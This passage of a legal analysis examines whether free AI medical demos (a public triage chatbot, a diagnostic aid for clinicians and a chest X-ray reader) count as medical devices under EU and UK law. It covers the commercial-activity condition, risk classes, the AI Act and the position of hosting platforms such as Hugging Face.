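In *Brain Products* (C-219/11, 2012), the Court of Justice held that a product for investigating the body is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. BioSemi sold a system that recorded electrical activity in the human brain. A competitor asked the German courts to stop the sales because the system had no CE marking, the mark by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU rules. BioSemi replied that the system was not for medical use. The directive's wording gave the competitor some support, since it listed "investigation" of a physiological process as a purpose without adding the word "medical".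 But the Court observed that plenty of sports equipment measures bodily functions without being medical.

This ruling is the strongest authority for a sincere "research only" label. A student who posts an X-ray classifier so that other programmers can study its errors is in much the same position as BioSemi. The ruling gives less support to a page that invites patients to upload their own scans, because BioSemi won on the premise that its product really had no medical purpose.

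*Snitem* (C-329/16, 2017) concerned a French rule that required national certification for software that helps doctors write prescriptions. Philips France, which sold such a program for intensive care units, challenged the rule with the industry association Snitem. The Court held that software is a medical device if one of its functions uses a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses, even if the software never acts on the body itself. It distinguished such software from programs that only store or transmit data, or that only repeat the contraindications printed in a medicine's leaflet.

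The holding applied only to that function of the software, so part of a program can be a device even if the rest is not. The holding also means that a chatbot can be a device even though it produces only words.

### How regulators decide whether software qualifies

National regulators work from guidance by the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of member state representatives. In June 2025, the group revised its non-binding *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), known as MDCG 2019-11 (now rev. 1). OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), an explanation for software companies, reports that the revision did not change the method for deciding whether software qualifies as a medical device. It mainly added examples and put more emphasis on a clearly written intended purpose.

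The method has five steps:

1. Is the product software, meaning instructions that turn input data into output data?
2. Is it an accessory to a device, or does it drive or influence one? If so, regulators treat it as part of that device or as an accessory.
3. Does it do more to the data than store, archive, communicate, losslessly compress or perform a "simple search"?
4. Does it do so for the benefit of individual patients?
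5. Does it have one of the medical purposes in the legal definition?

The third step excludes a page that finds the pneumonia chapter in a published guideline, because that is a simple search. The fourth excludes generic treatment pathways, scientific literature and medical atlases, because they are not for the benefit of individual patients. A chatbot that explains how doctors usually treat migraine can therefore reasonably be argued to fall outside the rules. That argument fails if the chatbot asks for the visitor's age, symptoms and current medicines and then recommends a treatment.

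Modern search tools may also fail the third step. A May 2025 working copy of the revision, the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), adds that a search is not "simple" if it contributes to a medical purpose. It gives searches that use natural language processing as an example, and almost any search step in an agentic demo uses it.

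All three versions of the student's program can pass the five steps. Version A, the triage chatbot, takes one person's symptoms and tells that person where to go for care. Version C, the X-ray reader, resembles one of the guidance's examples, systems that analyse X-ray images to suggest or exclude conditions. If version C only ran on public sample images and reported error rates, it would probably fail the fourth step, because no patient would benefit.

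EU and US law differ most on version B, which gives clinicians a list of possible diagnoses. In the United States, it has the best chance of falling outside the device definition, if clinicians can check the basis for its suggestions. The EU has no such exclusion. Version B closely fits the MDCG's description of decision support software, which combines general medical information with a patient's data to recommend a diagnosis or treatment, and such software is a device. Links to sources improve version B but do not take it out of the definition.

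Under the guidance, risk to patients is not a criterion for deciding whether software is a device. A nearly harmless symptom checker can therefore qualify, while a dangerous general chatbot might not. The MDR has no counterpart to FDA's published lists of software the agency chooses not to regulate. According to *Software*, a page from the Finnish regulator Fimea, the maker has to make the first assessment of whether its software is a device.

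### Rule 11 and the risk classes

A device's class determines how much checking it needs before release. The four classes, in rising order of risk, are I, IIa, IIb and III. Rule 11 of the MDR's Annex VIII covers most software. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa by default, but in IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors bodily processes is in IIa, or in IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

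To help makers apply the rule, the Medical Device Coordination Group borrows a table from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, which combines the patient's condition with the role of the output:

| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives care | Output informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

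Version C diagnoses pneumonia, which is at least a serious condition, so it belongs in class IIb or III. The guidance puts software that diagnoses acute stroke from images in class III. Version B could be in class IIa, like the guidance's example of software that ranks chemotherapy options for a doctor. But that example concerns a defined group of patients, and a free-text box accepts any case, including a suspected stroke. When several parts of the rules fit a device, the strictest one applies, so Version B could fall in a higher class.

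Version A is hard to classify. The table suggests class IIb for critical conditions because triage drives care, but the text of Rule 11 suggests class III because wrongly telling someone with a heart attack to stay at home can kill them. The student could restrict the demo to colds and sprains, but a visitor with chest pain would still use it.

None of the three is in class I, the only class in which manufacturers generally certify their own devices. OpenRegulatory describes class I as a small residual category, and the Johner Institute complains that many German authorities insist on class IIa or higher regardless of the rule. German courts have also heard a competitor's complaint that a dermatology app had been classified too low.

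From class IIa upward, a notified body must take part in the assessment. This is an independent organisation designated by a member state, equivalent to a British Approved Body. The manufacturer also needs a quality management system, a clinical evaluation, technical documentation that it keeps for at least ten years, and a person responsible for regulatory compliance. That person needs either a relevant degree and a year's experience in regulatory or quality work, or four years' experience. Very small firms can use someone external, who must be permanently available to them. A manufacturer outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it. One student could not realistically do all this for a course project.

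### What counts as a commercial activity

The MDR does not define commercial activity. The fullest official explanation is in the Blue Guide, the European Commission's (2022) guide to EU product rules. It is not legally binding but is key to interpreting those rules, according to the accountancy body ICAEW (2022). Section 2.2 defines commercial activity as providing goods "in a business related context". Non-profit organisations can also operate in such a context. Authorities judge each case on its facts, considering among other things how regularly someone supplies the product, what kind of product it is and what the supplier intends. Under the guide, "occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists" do not, in principle, take place in a business-related context.

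That sentence is the best thing a hobbyist maker can cite in any of the three systems, but the words "in principle" and "occasional" limit it. "Occasional" is a problem for a web page. A person who gives away a few home-made gadgets each Christmas supplies them occasionally, whereas a hosted demo is available all day and may serve hundreds of strangers a week.

The hobbyist can reply that regularity is a sign of business, and that leaving one free program running does not indicate a business. That seems the better reading, though the guide does not clearly support either side because it was written with physical goods in mind. It counts each individual product separately and requires a transfer of ownership, possession or some other right. Visitors to a demo receive only permission to use it. The guide treats loans and hire as transfers and does not require a physical handover, so the lack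 of a download probably does not help the hobbyist.

The other two factors, the product's characteristics and the supplier's intentions, are less troublesome. The guide does not explain which characteristics matter. An authority might argue that triage software is the kind of thing companies make, and a polished page with a logo and a product name would support that argument. The supplier's intentions are usually clear from the page, at least when it mentions no prices, company or waiting list.

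An earlier edition of the guide also treated sales between private individuals on online marketplaces as generally not commercial. The law firm Cooley (2022) noticed that the 2022 edition had dropped this passage, which gives authorities more room to argue that private sellers on platforms are making products available. The change affects a person who charges for access to a demo, even a small amount, more than one who gives it away. The 2022 edition keeps the sentence on hobbyists, and the British government's guidance on the EU's newer general safety law, *EU Regulation 2023/988 on General Product Safety*, repeats the same test.

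### Five borderline makers

The student might link to a CV on the page, hoping the demo will lead to a job. That is a kind of economic motive, but if it were enough to make the demo commercial, most student software would be commercial, which is an implausible reading of the guide. A freelancer's demo probably is commercial if the page advertises AI development for clinics at a daily rate, because the demo then advertises a business.

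A university lab's activity can count as commercial even though the lab is non-profit. It looks fairly commercial if the lab regularly releases tools, maintains them for outside users and is considering a spin-off company. A one-off demo that accompanies a paper is much closer to a hobbyist project. The Johner Institute warns that many universities underestimate what device law requires once they place a product on the market, and advises them to separate research from development.

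Article 5(5) of the MDR lets university hospitals make and use devices in-house under lighter rules if they can show that no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. This exemption covers only devices that the hospital uses internally and does not transfer to anyone else, so it no longer applies once a hospital puts its in-house tool on a public page.

The words "whether in return for payment or free of charge" clearly cover a start-up's free trial. The trial exists to win customers, so the supply is commercial even if no visitor ever pays. Calling it a "beta" is unlikely to change that. The Blue Guide excludes transfers of pre-production units for testing, but a product open to every internet user is hard to describe as still being manufactured.

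Donations fall between these cases, and neither the MDR nor the Blue Guide mentions them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, on the security of digital products, does not cover medical devices, but its recitals offer an analogy. Under them, accepting donations with no intention of making a profit is not commercial, but accepting more than the product costs to develop and provide can be. Another sign of commercial activity is requiring users to let the supplier use their personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility. By this analogy, a "buy me a coffee" button that pays for server time looks safe, but collecting visitors' symptoms to sell as a dataset looks risky.

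The most disputed case is a clinic that uses a hobbyist's demo on its patients. The Johner Institute holds that using a device in a doctor's office or hospital counts as a commercial activity even if it makes no profit. If so, one clinic could turn a student's hobby into a regulated business without the student knowing. This reading doesn't fit the MDR's wording well, because the definition concerns a "supply" in the course of a commercial activity, and the Blue Guide focuses on whoever provides the goods. The clinic's conduct is therefore weak evidence that the student is acting commercially. It may matter a good deal for the clinic itself, which is treating patients with a device that nobody has assessed and can't rely on the in-house exemption because it did not make the device.

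### Services offered online into the Union

Article 6 of the MDR covers devices and services that reach people in the EU over the internet. Its first paragraph requires a device to comply with the regulation if someone offers it to a person established in the Union "by means of information society services". EU law defines these as services normally provided for remuneration, at a distance, by electronic means and at the recipient's request.

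A regulator could use this against a hobbyist, because the paragraph doesn't mention commercial activity. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face are businesses that provide information society services, so a student who posts a demo there arguably offers a device by means of such a service, whatever the student's motives. The recital behind Article 6 supports the opposite reading. It requires compliance where the product "is placed on the market" or the service "is provided in the Union", and the commercial condition applies to placing on the market. The article's heading, "Distance sales", also supports that reading. It seems unlikely that lawmakers meant to regulate hobbyists online but not offline, though the Court of Justice does not appear to have settled the point.

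The second paragraph covers devices that are not placed on the market but are used in a commercial activity to provide an online diagnostic or therapeutic service to people in the Union. The typical case is a company abroad that keeps its software on its own servers and sends patients only the result. Such a company cannot avoid the rules by arguing that it supplied a service and not a product. The paragraph would cover a telemedicine firm that ran a copy of version C on European patients' X-rays, even for free. It would not cover the student, because it explicitly requires commercial activity.

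Anyone covered by either paragraph must, on request, give an authority the device's EU declaration of conformity, which a hobbyist will not have. Member states may also, on public health grounds, order a provider of online services to stop its activity. They would mainly use this power against websites and platforms.

For makers outside Europe, it also matters whether the offer targets the EU. Under the European Commission's guide, a website does not target the EU just because people there can open it. Authorities consider its languages, delivery areas and payment methods. These factors suit shops better than free demos, but a student in Ohio who posts an English page can reasonably argue that it does not target the EU. The argument is weaker if the chatbot answers in Polish and tells people to call 112, the European emergency number.

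Putting into service is the other possible way around the commercial condition, because the MDR requires a device to comply when it is put into service. This happens when the final user first has the device ready for its purpose. The definition refers to a device that "has been made available to the final user" on the Union market, which seems to include the commercial condition. But the MDR also treats devices that a hospital makes for itself as put into service, though nobody has supplied them to anyone. The Blue Guide describes putting into service as first use by the end user, while noting that medical device law may differ. A strict authority could therefore say that a visitor who first types symptoms into version A has put it into service. That reading would make the Blue Guide's sentence about hobbyists almost pointless for devices, which is a good reason to doubt it.

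### Whether a web page can be a demonstration

Makers call these programs "demos", and Article 21(3) of the MDR prevents member states from obstructing the showing of non-compliant devices at trade fairs, exhibitions, demonstrations or similar events. A visible sign must state that the device is only for presentation or demonstration and cannot be made available until it complies.

A permanent public page fits this rule poorly, because the words "similar events" suggest an occasion with a beginning and an end. The Blue Guide has a matching exclusion for products displayed or operated "under controlled conditions", which it explains as expert operators and limits on the public's contact with the product. Members of the public operate a hosted demo alone, usually on their own symptoms. A student who ran version C on sample images during an online conference would come much closer to fitting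 the rule, especially with the upload button switched off.

The usual "not medical advice" disclaimer would also be the wrong sign, because it warns visitors not to rely on the output without stating that the product does not comply with device law. The rule hardly matters for a hobbyist, since someone with no commercial activity does not need it. It matters more to a start-up that calls its free trial a "demo", hoping the name will keep it outside device law.

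A maker could also try to present a demo as part of a clinical investigation, because the definitions of making available and putting into service exclude investigational devices. The MDR defines a clinical investigation as a systematic investigation on people to assess a device's safety or performance, and sets separate requirements for it, including ethical review. A student writing a thesis on the agent's accuracy who logs visitors' conversations and follows up on how they fared may have started one unintentionally.

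### The three versions under EU law

| | A: triage for the public | B: diagnoses for clinicians | C: chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device? | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it only tests the model |
| Likely class | IIb or III | IIa or higher | IIb or III |
| Student posts it free as a hobby | Probably no manufacturer's duties | Probably none | Probably none |
| Start-up posts it as a free trial | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |

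Whether the rules apply depends far more on the maker's circumstances than on what the program does. The same code can be unregulated on a student's account and unlawful on a company's. This is odd for patients, who face the same risk either way and may not be able to tell the accounts apart.

If the student turns version A into a paid app, the full duties, including assessment by a notified body, apply before the first sale. While the demo remains a hobby, the general safety law does not apply either, because it has the same commercial condition. The new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

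### The reform of the MDR and the AI Act

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a broad revision of the MDR, mainly to reduce costs and delays for manufacturers. It would rewrite Rule 11 so that some software falls into a lower class. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both agree. The MDR itself took from September 2012 to April 2017 to pass, so the proposal is probably still under negotiation. The change to Rule 11 would help small companies but make little difference to hobbyists, because whether the MDR applies to them depends on the commercial condition, not on the class of their software.

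The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a second set of duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. According to a RAPS report on MDCG guidance about the Act, a medical AI product is high-risk if it is a device, or a safety component of one, and needs third-party assessment under device law. In practice that means class IIa and above, so all three versions would be high-risk if a company released them. A hobbyist's demo that falls outside the MDR needs no third-party assessment under device law, so it would not be high-risk by this route.

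Version A may also fall under the AI Act's list of high-risk uses that don't depend on device law, which includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The entry appears beside systems that classify emergency calls and dispatch ambulances, so it is probably aimed at emergency services and hospitals, not at a chatbot that people consult at home. Even if the entry covers version A, the Act's duties apply only once someone places a system on the market or puts it into service. Placing on the market requires commercial activity, as it does under the MDR. Putting into service means supplying the system for first use to a "deployer", a term that excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional reasons but includes a clinician who uses a free triage demo at work. The hobbyist is therefore slightly more exposed under the AI Act than under the MDR.

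The AI Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are placed on the market or put into service as high-risk systems. A company that publishes the code of version C under an open licence and offers it to hospitals is therefore not exempt. The duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI also still applies, though most hosted demos meet it in their titles. Open-source makers sometimes believe that the Act does not apply to them, and the Johner Institute writes that it imposes no requirements on open-source AI systems, but both views overstate the exemption.

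The 2026 amendments mostly postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, to December 2027 for the Act's own list of uses, which includes emergency triage, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They appear to have kept the link between a device's class and its high-risk status. The MDR proposal would loosen that link by moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most high-risk duties do not apply directly. Until the high-risk duties start to apply, a start-up that offers version A in Europe has to satisfy only the MDR.

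## United Kingdom law: free software and stated purpose

British law defines placing on the market to include free supply, whether or not the supplier is in business. A hobbyist who posts a free medical demo for people in Great Britain therefore can't rely on the commercial activity condition that probably protects hobbyists in the EU. If a student's free triage agent is a device, the student has probably placed it on the market and taken on a manufacturer's duties. The student's better argument is that the agent isn't a device, and for some symptom checkers that argument is stronger in Great Britain than in the US or the EU.

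The UK has two sets of device rules. England, Wales and Scotland use *The Medical Devices Regulations 2002* (2002), which put older EU directives into British law and which the government has amended since Brexit. Northern Ireland uses the EU's MDR under the Windsor Framework, a UK-EU agreement on trade rules there. Since 28 May 2026, makers of most devices for Northern Ireland have had to register them in EUDAMED, the EU's device database, instead of with the MHRA. Someone who supplied a demo only in Northern Ireland could rely on the MDR's commercial condition. But people anywhere in the UK can open a public web page, so a student in Belfast or Leeds probably has to consider the British rules.

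### Placing on the market without a business

Regulation 2 defines a medical device in nearly the same terms as the international definition, and it explicitly includes software. The British list of medical purposes omits prediction and prognosis, which the EU list includes. This omission gives makers limited help, because MHRA considers software that estimates a person's future risk of a disease likely to be a device.

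The term "manufacturer" also covers someone who gives a ready-made product its intended purpose as a device, with a view to marketing it under their own name. That fits a student who takes a general open-weight model and writes the instructions that turn it into a triage agent.

Placing on the market means first making a new or fully refurbished device available, "in return for payment or free of charge", with a view to distribution or use on the British market. Putting into service means first making the device available to a final user in Great Britain. Neither definition mentions "commercial activity". The phrase appears in MHRA's *Registration of medical devices* (July 2026) only where the agency quotes the EU definitions that apply in Northern Ireland.

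That document has three software examples. A hospital that develops software people can open only on its own premises has put it into service but not placed it on the market, so registration is voluntary and free. A hospital trust that gives its software to another trust, or a hospital that distributes software through a commercial app store, has placed it on the market and must register. Since April 2026, MHRA has also charged an annual fee for devices on the British market. None of the examples is a private individual's free web page, but they seem to depend on whether the software goes beyond the maker's own organisation, which a public demo does as soon as it is published.

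With some exceptions, nobody may place a device on the market or put it into service unless it meets the "essential requirements", the basic standards for safety and performance. The same rule covers a maker who puts a device into service without placing it on the market.

### Freeware, source code and web pages

MHRA's fullest guidance on software is *Medical device stand-alone software including apps (including IVDMDs)* (2022). IVDMDs are devices for testing samples such as blood. The 43-page PDF is on the government page *Medical devices* (2014). MHRA last updated it in July 2023, after Great Britain extended the period in which it accepts devices with the EU's CE marking.

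MHRA includes freeware, open-source software and source code among the computer programs that the Regulations can cover, though source code counts only if the maker provides all the information needed to install it. Interactive web pages are in a separate group of "functional documents", which need another program, such as a browser, to work. That group also includes spreadsheets with complex calculations and PDF files that reproduce a treatment flow chart with working links. MHRA says the Regulations apply to every method of distribution and to products "placed on the market" rather than sold.

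A typical Hugging Face demo with public code belongs on both lists. Taking down the running demo but leaving the code online may not be enough to avoid the Regulations, though MHRA says only that they "may apply" to uncompiled software. A student who publishes code alongside a paper, without suggesting that anyone use it on patients, still has a reasonable case that the Regulations don't apply.

The hobbyist's best argument about the word "market" comes from the history of the British definition, which derives from an EU directive. The European Commission's interpretative document on that directive explained market supply in terms of commercial activity. MHRA quoted that document in version 1.06 of its software guidance, but version 1.10 quotes the British definition instead. A court could still decide that "market" implies some kind of trade. The words "free of charge" make this harder,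 as does the NHS's guidance for developers, *What it means to place medical devices on the UK market*, which includes devices provided for free in the term.

Calling the demo research doesn't help much either. The definition of placing on the market excludes devices intended for clinical investigation, but regulation 2 limits these to devices for use by a registered medical practitioner, or another person with a suitable professional qualification, when investigating the device in an adequate clinical environment. A public page where strangers type in their own symptoms does not meet those conditions.

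A student in Ohio has a better argument that the rules don't apply, because the definition covers only devices made available with a view to distribution or use on the British market. A manufacturer abroad normally acts through a "UK responsible person", who registers the device, but it is unclear when a foreign web page triggers this duty. According to *Chapter 10 Software as a medical device*, respondents to a government consultation on device law wanted clearer requirements for software that reaches the UK through websites hosted abroad, and a clearer definition of "placing on the market".

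### Why a disclaimer fails

As in the EU, a device's intended purpose depends on what the manufacturer says in the labelling, instructions and promotional materials. For software, the MHRA counts the landing page, the app store description and category, adverts and the manufacturer's social media channels as promotion. A hobbyist's equivalents are the demo's title, its description on the hosting platform and any post announcing it. Testimonials count if the manufacturer repeats them, so a visitor's comment that the demo spotted their appendicitis becomes the hobbyist's claim if the hobbyist copies it into the description.

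MHRA also lists words that tend to indicate a medical purpose, including "triage", "symptom checker", "screening", "detects" and "predicts". The student's label for version A is on this list.

Under the guidance, an app that qualifies as a device must comply with the Regulations if its maker places it on the market for a medical purpose, even if it is labelled "for information only" or "for research use only". A general statement such as "this product is not a medical device" is not acceptable if the maker makes or implies medical claims elsewhere. The reasoning is the same as in the EU, where a disclaimer is only one of the manufacturer's statements.

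When a page gives mixed signals, MHRA asks what an objective observer would conclude. It also considers how the product works and how a consumer would perceive its use, and it does not treat the manufacturer's own view as decisive. The Regulations mention only labelling, instructions and promotion, so MHRA's approach goes somewhat further, and a hobbyist could dispute it.

Leaving details out of the intended purpose also works against the maker. In *Crafting an intended purpose*, MHRA says it will assume the largest possible patient population if the manufacturer doesn't specify one, and the widest application if the manufacturer lists no contraindications. The manufacturer must then show that the product is safe and effective across that whole population. One of the agency's examples is an AI program for diabetic eye disease trained only on people aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes. Its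 makers should state those limits and list type 1 diabetes as a contraindication. If the student doesn't specify whose X-rays version C can read, MHRA would presumably assume that it is for newborns as well as adults.

### Language models and foreseeable misuse

MHRA's most useful comments on language models are in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (29 July 2026), its guidance on AI tools that listen to a consultation and write it up. Many of these tools run on general-purpose language models, and most of MHRA's reasoning would apply equally to a chatbot.

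MHRA says that using a particular technology does not determine a product's intended purpose, so a language model isn't a device just because it could answer medical questions. The agency accepts that generative AI sometimes goes beyond its purpose, with or without prompting from the user, and says that misuse and unintended outputs do not "inherently" create a new intended purpose. This favours makers more than the American rule, under which a maker's knowledge of how people use a product can be evidence of intent. If a hobbyist's text summariser occasionally offers a diagnosis, MHRA would not treat it as a device for that reason alone.

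The MHRA expects manufacturers to design products that behave consistently with their stated purpose, and to consider what a reasonable user would expect from how they present the product. Manufacturers should reduce the risks of hallucination and reasonably foreseeable misuse first through design, then through other protective measures, and only then through warnings, which the agency ranks lowest for reducing risk. Most hobbyist demos rely on a warning alone. A design measure for a student's chatbot might block replies that name a drug dose.

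Examples show that both a manufacturer's claims and a tool's features can make it a medical device. A tool that only summarises a consultation is not a device, but it becomes one if the manufacturer advertises it as a tool that "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A product described as a summariser, with disclaimers, is also a device if it includes an "insights" button that suggests diagnoses and treatments, because the interface highlights a medical function. A warning beside the button doesn't change this.

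MHRA also treats an agent as a device if it analyses the transcript, decides which follow-up tests the patient needs and orders them without a clinician's approval. An agentic demo that only searches and makes suggestions is less autonomous, but the agency's other examples show that software can be a device even when a clinician reviews its suggestions. Manufacturers should reassess whether the rules apply each time they change the product. Someone who edits a demo's instructions several times in an afternoon would have to reassess it after each edit.

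### The AI Airlock workshop

The AI Airlock is MHRA's regulatory sandbox, where the agency and companies work through regulatory problems with AI medical devices. On 5 February 2026 it held a workshop on how to define the purpose of products built on language models. Participants came from MHRA, the NHS, NICE (which advises the NHS on treatments and technology), industry, clinical practice and universities, and included patient representatives. The PHG Foundation, which co-facilitated the workshop, led the drafting of MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*. MHRA states on the document's first page that it is not an MHRA policy position, so everything in it about where the line should fall is the participants' opinion.

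Participants discussed two real products. TORTUS makes an AI note-taker for clinicians, which it has declared a low-risk device. Numan sells a health coach called Nu as a wellness tool and wants to add explanations of customers' blood test results. Participants thought Nu would approach the boundary of medical device regulation once it began to interpret an individual's medical data, or once Numan claimed it could manage, diagnose or treat a condition.

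The participants thought that certain verbs in a statement of purpose tend to imply a medical purpose: alleviate, analyse, assess, diagnose, estimate, evaluate, prescribe, reduce and screen. They said the same of nouns such as "disease", "disorder" and "syndrome", and of outputs about changes in dose or treatment. They also cautioned that single words are not enough without context. "Analyse" and "estimate" appear in the description of almost any AI program, so a hobbyist would gain little by avoiding all nine verbs.

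They suggested that whether a product counts as a device could depend on how the model words its replies. They did not think "You may have this disease" made a product a device, because it leaves the decision to the user. They thought "You have this disease" probably did, and that in such cases the product's actual function and risks should outweigh the manufacturer's stated intent or a simple disclaimer.

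A student should not rely on the first half of this. MHRA's guidance on symptom checkers covers software that shows how likely a condition is, and for products aimed at the public, an "indicative diagnosis" may be enough to put the software in a higher class. Adding "may" to every reply would not take a demo outside the guidance or rule out the higher class. Model output also varies, so in a single conversation the same demo could fall on both sides of the participants' line.

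Letting function outweigh intent would also be hard to reconcile with the current Regulations, which define a device by what its manufacturer intends. MHRA's objective observer test already often leads to the same result, since function is usually visible on the page. The two approaches would differ most for general chatbots, which can diagnose although their makers don't present them as diagnostic tools. The participants strongly recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice, but they recognised that strict safeguards may lead users to leave a restricted product for a general model that answers anything.

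### Versions A, B and C in Great Britain

Version A, the triage chatbot for the public, has a better chance of falling outside device law in Great Britain than elsewhere. MHRA's *Appendix 1* to the software guidance covers symptom checkers, including those that use AI chatbots, and says that software that "only signposts the user to suitable care", such as a GP or an emergency department, is unlikely to be a device. Two of the program's three answers, seeing a doctor and going to an emergency department, are signposting. "Stay at home" is more doubtful, because it tells the visitor that no care is needed.

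The exemption is hard for a language model to meet. Software is likely to be a device if it lists conditions that match the symptoms, indicates how likely they are or recommends treatment, even first aid. A chatbot that explains why someone should see a doctor will often do at least one of these things. The student could reduce the risk by having the program display only one of three fixed messages, whatever the model writes. Calling the page "Find the right NHS service" instead of "AI Triage" would also help, provided that the program does nothing more.

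If version A is a device, MHRA puts it in class I unless it allows "direct diagnosis", in which case it is in class IIa and needs an Approved Body. Software allows direct diagnosis if it provides a diagnosis by itself or supplies decisive information for one, or if its maker claims that it can perform or support a clinician's diagnostic work. These classes are lower than those under the MDR's Rule 11 because Great Britain still uses the classification rules of the old EU directive.

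Version B, the clinicians' tool, is harder to exclude. MHRA excludes software that only provides reference information, because professionals then rely on their own knowledge, but it usually treats software that applies automated reasoning as a device. A search page that returns passages from a guideline would be excluded. Version B proposes diagnoses from a particular patient's details, which is similar to the agency's July example of a tool that suggests diagnoses for a clinician to review. The tool in that example showed little or none of its reasoning, so version B would have a stronger case for exclusion if it showed its reasoning in full, though Great Britain has no equivalent of the four American criteria. Version B is probably a class IIa device.

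Version C, the chest X-ray reader, is a device unless it only tests the model, the same exception as in the EU. It names likely findings such as pneumonia, so it is in at least class IIa.

| | A: triage for the public | B: diagnoses for clinicians | C: chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device in Great Britain? | Probably not if it only directs people to care; otherwise yes | Probably | Yes, unless it only tests the model |
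| Likely class | I, or IIa if it suggests a diagnosis | IIa | IIa |
| Free hobby demo, Great Britain | Full duties if it is a device | Full duties | Full duties |
| Free hobby demo, Northern Ireland | Probably none | Probably none | Probably none |

The third row describes the law on paper. Whether MHRA pursues students is a matter for the enforcement record.

### How far reform has got

The government is replacing the 2002 rules in stages. In 2025 it updated the duties that apply after a product's release, and *Implementation of the future regulations* listed a second instrument for 2026, covering the requirements before release. MHRA (2026) published a draft, the Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026, on 8 May and invited comments. According to Trotter and Read (2026), in *Draft Medical Devices (amendment) Regulations 2026*, the comment survey was open until 19 June, and the first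 part, on access to the British market, should take effect about six months after the Regulations. The draft does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

The draft would bring Great Britain closer to the EU's device rules and update the classification rules, so some products may change class, according to the law firm Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime* (2026). Software could lose much of the advantage of its current lower classification, and a symptom checker that can self-certify today might need assessment by an Approved Body. Hobbyists would benefit more if Great Britain also adopted the EU's commercial condition, but it could adopt stricter classes and evidence rules without doing so.

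Two further reforms are at an earlier stage. In September 2026 the government proposed amendments to its Health Bill that would support a future licensing regime for devices (Healthcare Today, *MHRA regulatory reform amendments tabled*, 2026). The next month it accepted all 44 recommendations of an independent commission on AI in healthcare (Robinson, *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*, 2026). Ministers describe the result as a more proportionate approach that covers a product's whole life.

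## The legal position of hosting platforms

A regulator or an injured visitor has good reason to contact the hosting company first, because it has lawyers, a registered address and the ability to take the page offline. A student who posts a triage agent may be hard to identify and probably has little money. In the EU, the UK and the US, a company that only stores and runs other people's programs is generally not their manufacturer. In the EU and the UK, however, a host that ignores a clear complaint that one of its demos is an unapproved device risks losing its protection from liability. In the US, the host can usually leave the page up after such a complaint.

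### The EU guidance on app platforms

The Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2025-4* (2025) sets out EU regulators' view of app stores and similar sites. The group published it on 16 June 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *New MDCG guidance clarifies rules for medical device software*. The guidance is not legally binding, according to the European Commission's *Guidance* page. It also covers software that reaches Northern Ireland through online platforms, according to Kemp (2025) in *MDCG 2025-4*, a notice to members of a British trade association.

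A manufacturer places software on the market by uploading it, and makes it available for as long as the page stays up. These terms apply only to commercial activity, so they cover a start-up's upload but probably not a hobbyist's.

The platform's role depends on whose software it offers and how:

- **Its own medical software.** The platform is an "economic operator", the EU term for a business with duties in a product's supply chain.
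- **Other people's software, as a go-between.** The platform is an intermediary and is neither a distributor nor an importer. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services, sets its duties.
- **Other people's software, which it supplies to users itself.** If the platform transfers ownership or some other right to the user, it is a distributor. If the platform is in the EU and the manufacturer is not, it is an importer.

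The MDR requires distributors to check, among other things, that a device has a CE marking and an EU declaration of conformity before they supply it. A student's demo has neither, so a platform that counted as a distributor could not lawfully offer it.

Under the guidance, a platform can become a distributor or importer when the manufacturer gives it an app "in a commercial or non-commercial activity". The group appears to mean that the platform's own business can make the supply commercial even if the maker's upload was not. A hosting company that offered a student's free triage agent to the public as part of its own service could therefore have a distributor's duties, even if the student had no duties.

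### Platforms that run or feature a demo

The group wrote its guidance with app stores in mind, and the guidance describes a user "downloading the app". A hosted demo instead runs on the platform's servers, often on a graphics chip that the platform pays for.

OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-4* (2026) suggests that a platform's role depends on who contracts with the user, who grants access, who receives payment and who first supplies the app in the EU. Under Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), visitors contract with the company, but a maker who sets a repository to public grants every user a licence to use its contents. For a student's free demo, the four questions give mixed answers:

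| Question | Answer for a free demo on Hugging Face | Suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Who contracts with the visitor? | Hugging Face, for use of the site | Distributor, weakly |
| Who grants access? | The maker, by making the demo public | Intermediary |
| Who receives payment? | Nobody, or Hugging Face if the visitor buys more chip time | Unclear |
| Who first supplies the app? | The maker, by uploading it | Intermediary |

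Hugging Face is better read as an intermediary, because the maker decides what the demo does, who can see it and when it changes. That reading is a little harder to defend when a visitor pays the platform for more time with a medical demo.

An intermediary also needs to qualify for the protection that Article 6 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* gives to hosts. The article protects a company from liability for information it stores at a user's request, as long as it does not know that the information is illegal. Running a program involves more than storing a file, but the Act's recitals treat web hosting and cloud computing as hosting, and both involve running customers' code. It is less clear that the protection covers a chatbot's reply. The reply did not exist when the student uploaded the program, so a claimant could argue that no user "provided" it. The host could answer that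 the reply comes from a program the student wrote and controls. The EU's Court of Justice does not appear to have decided the point.

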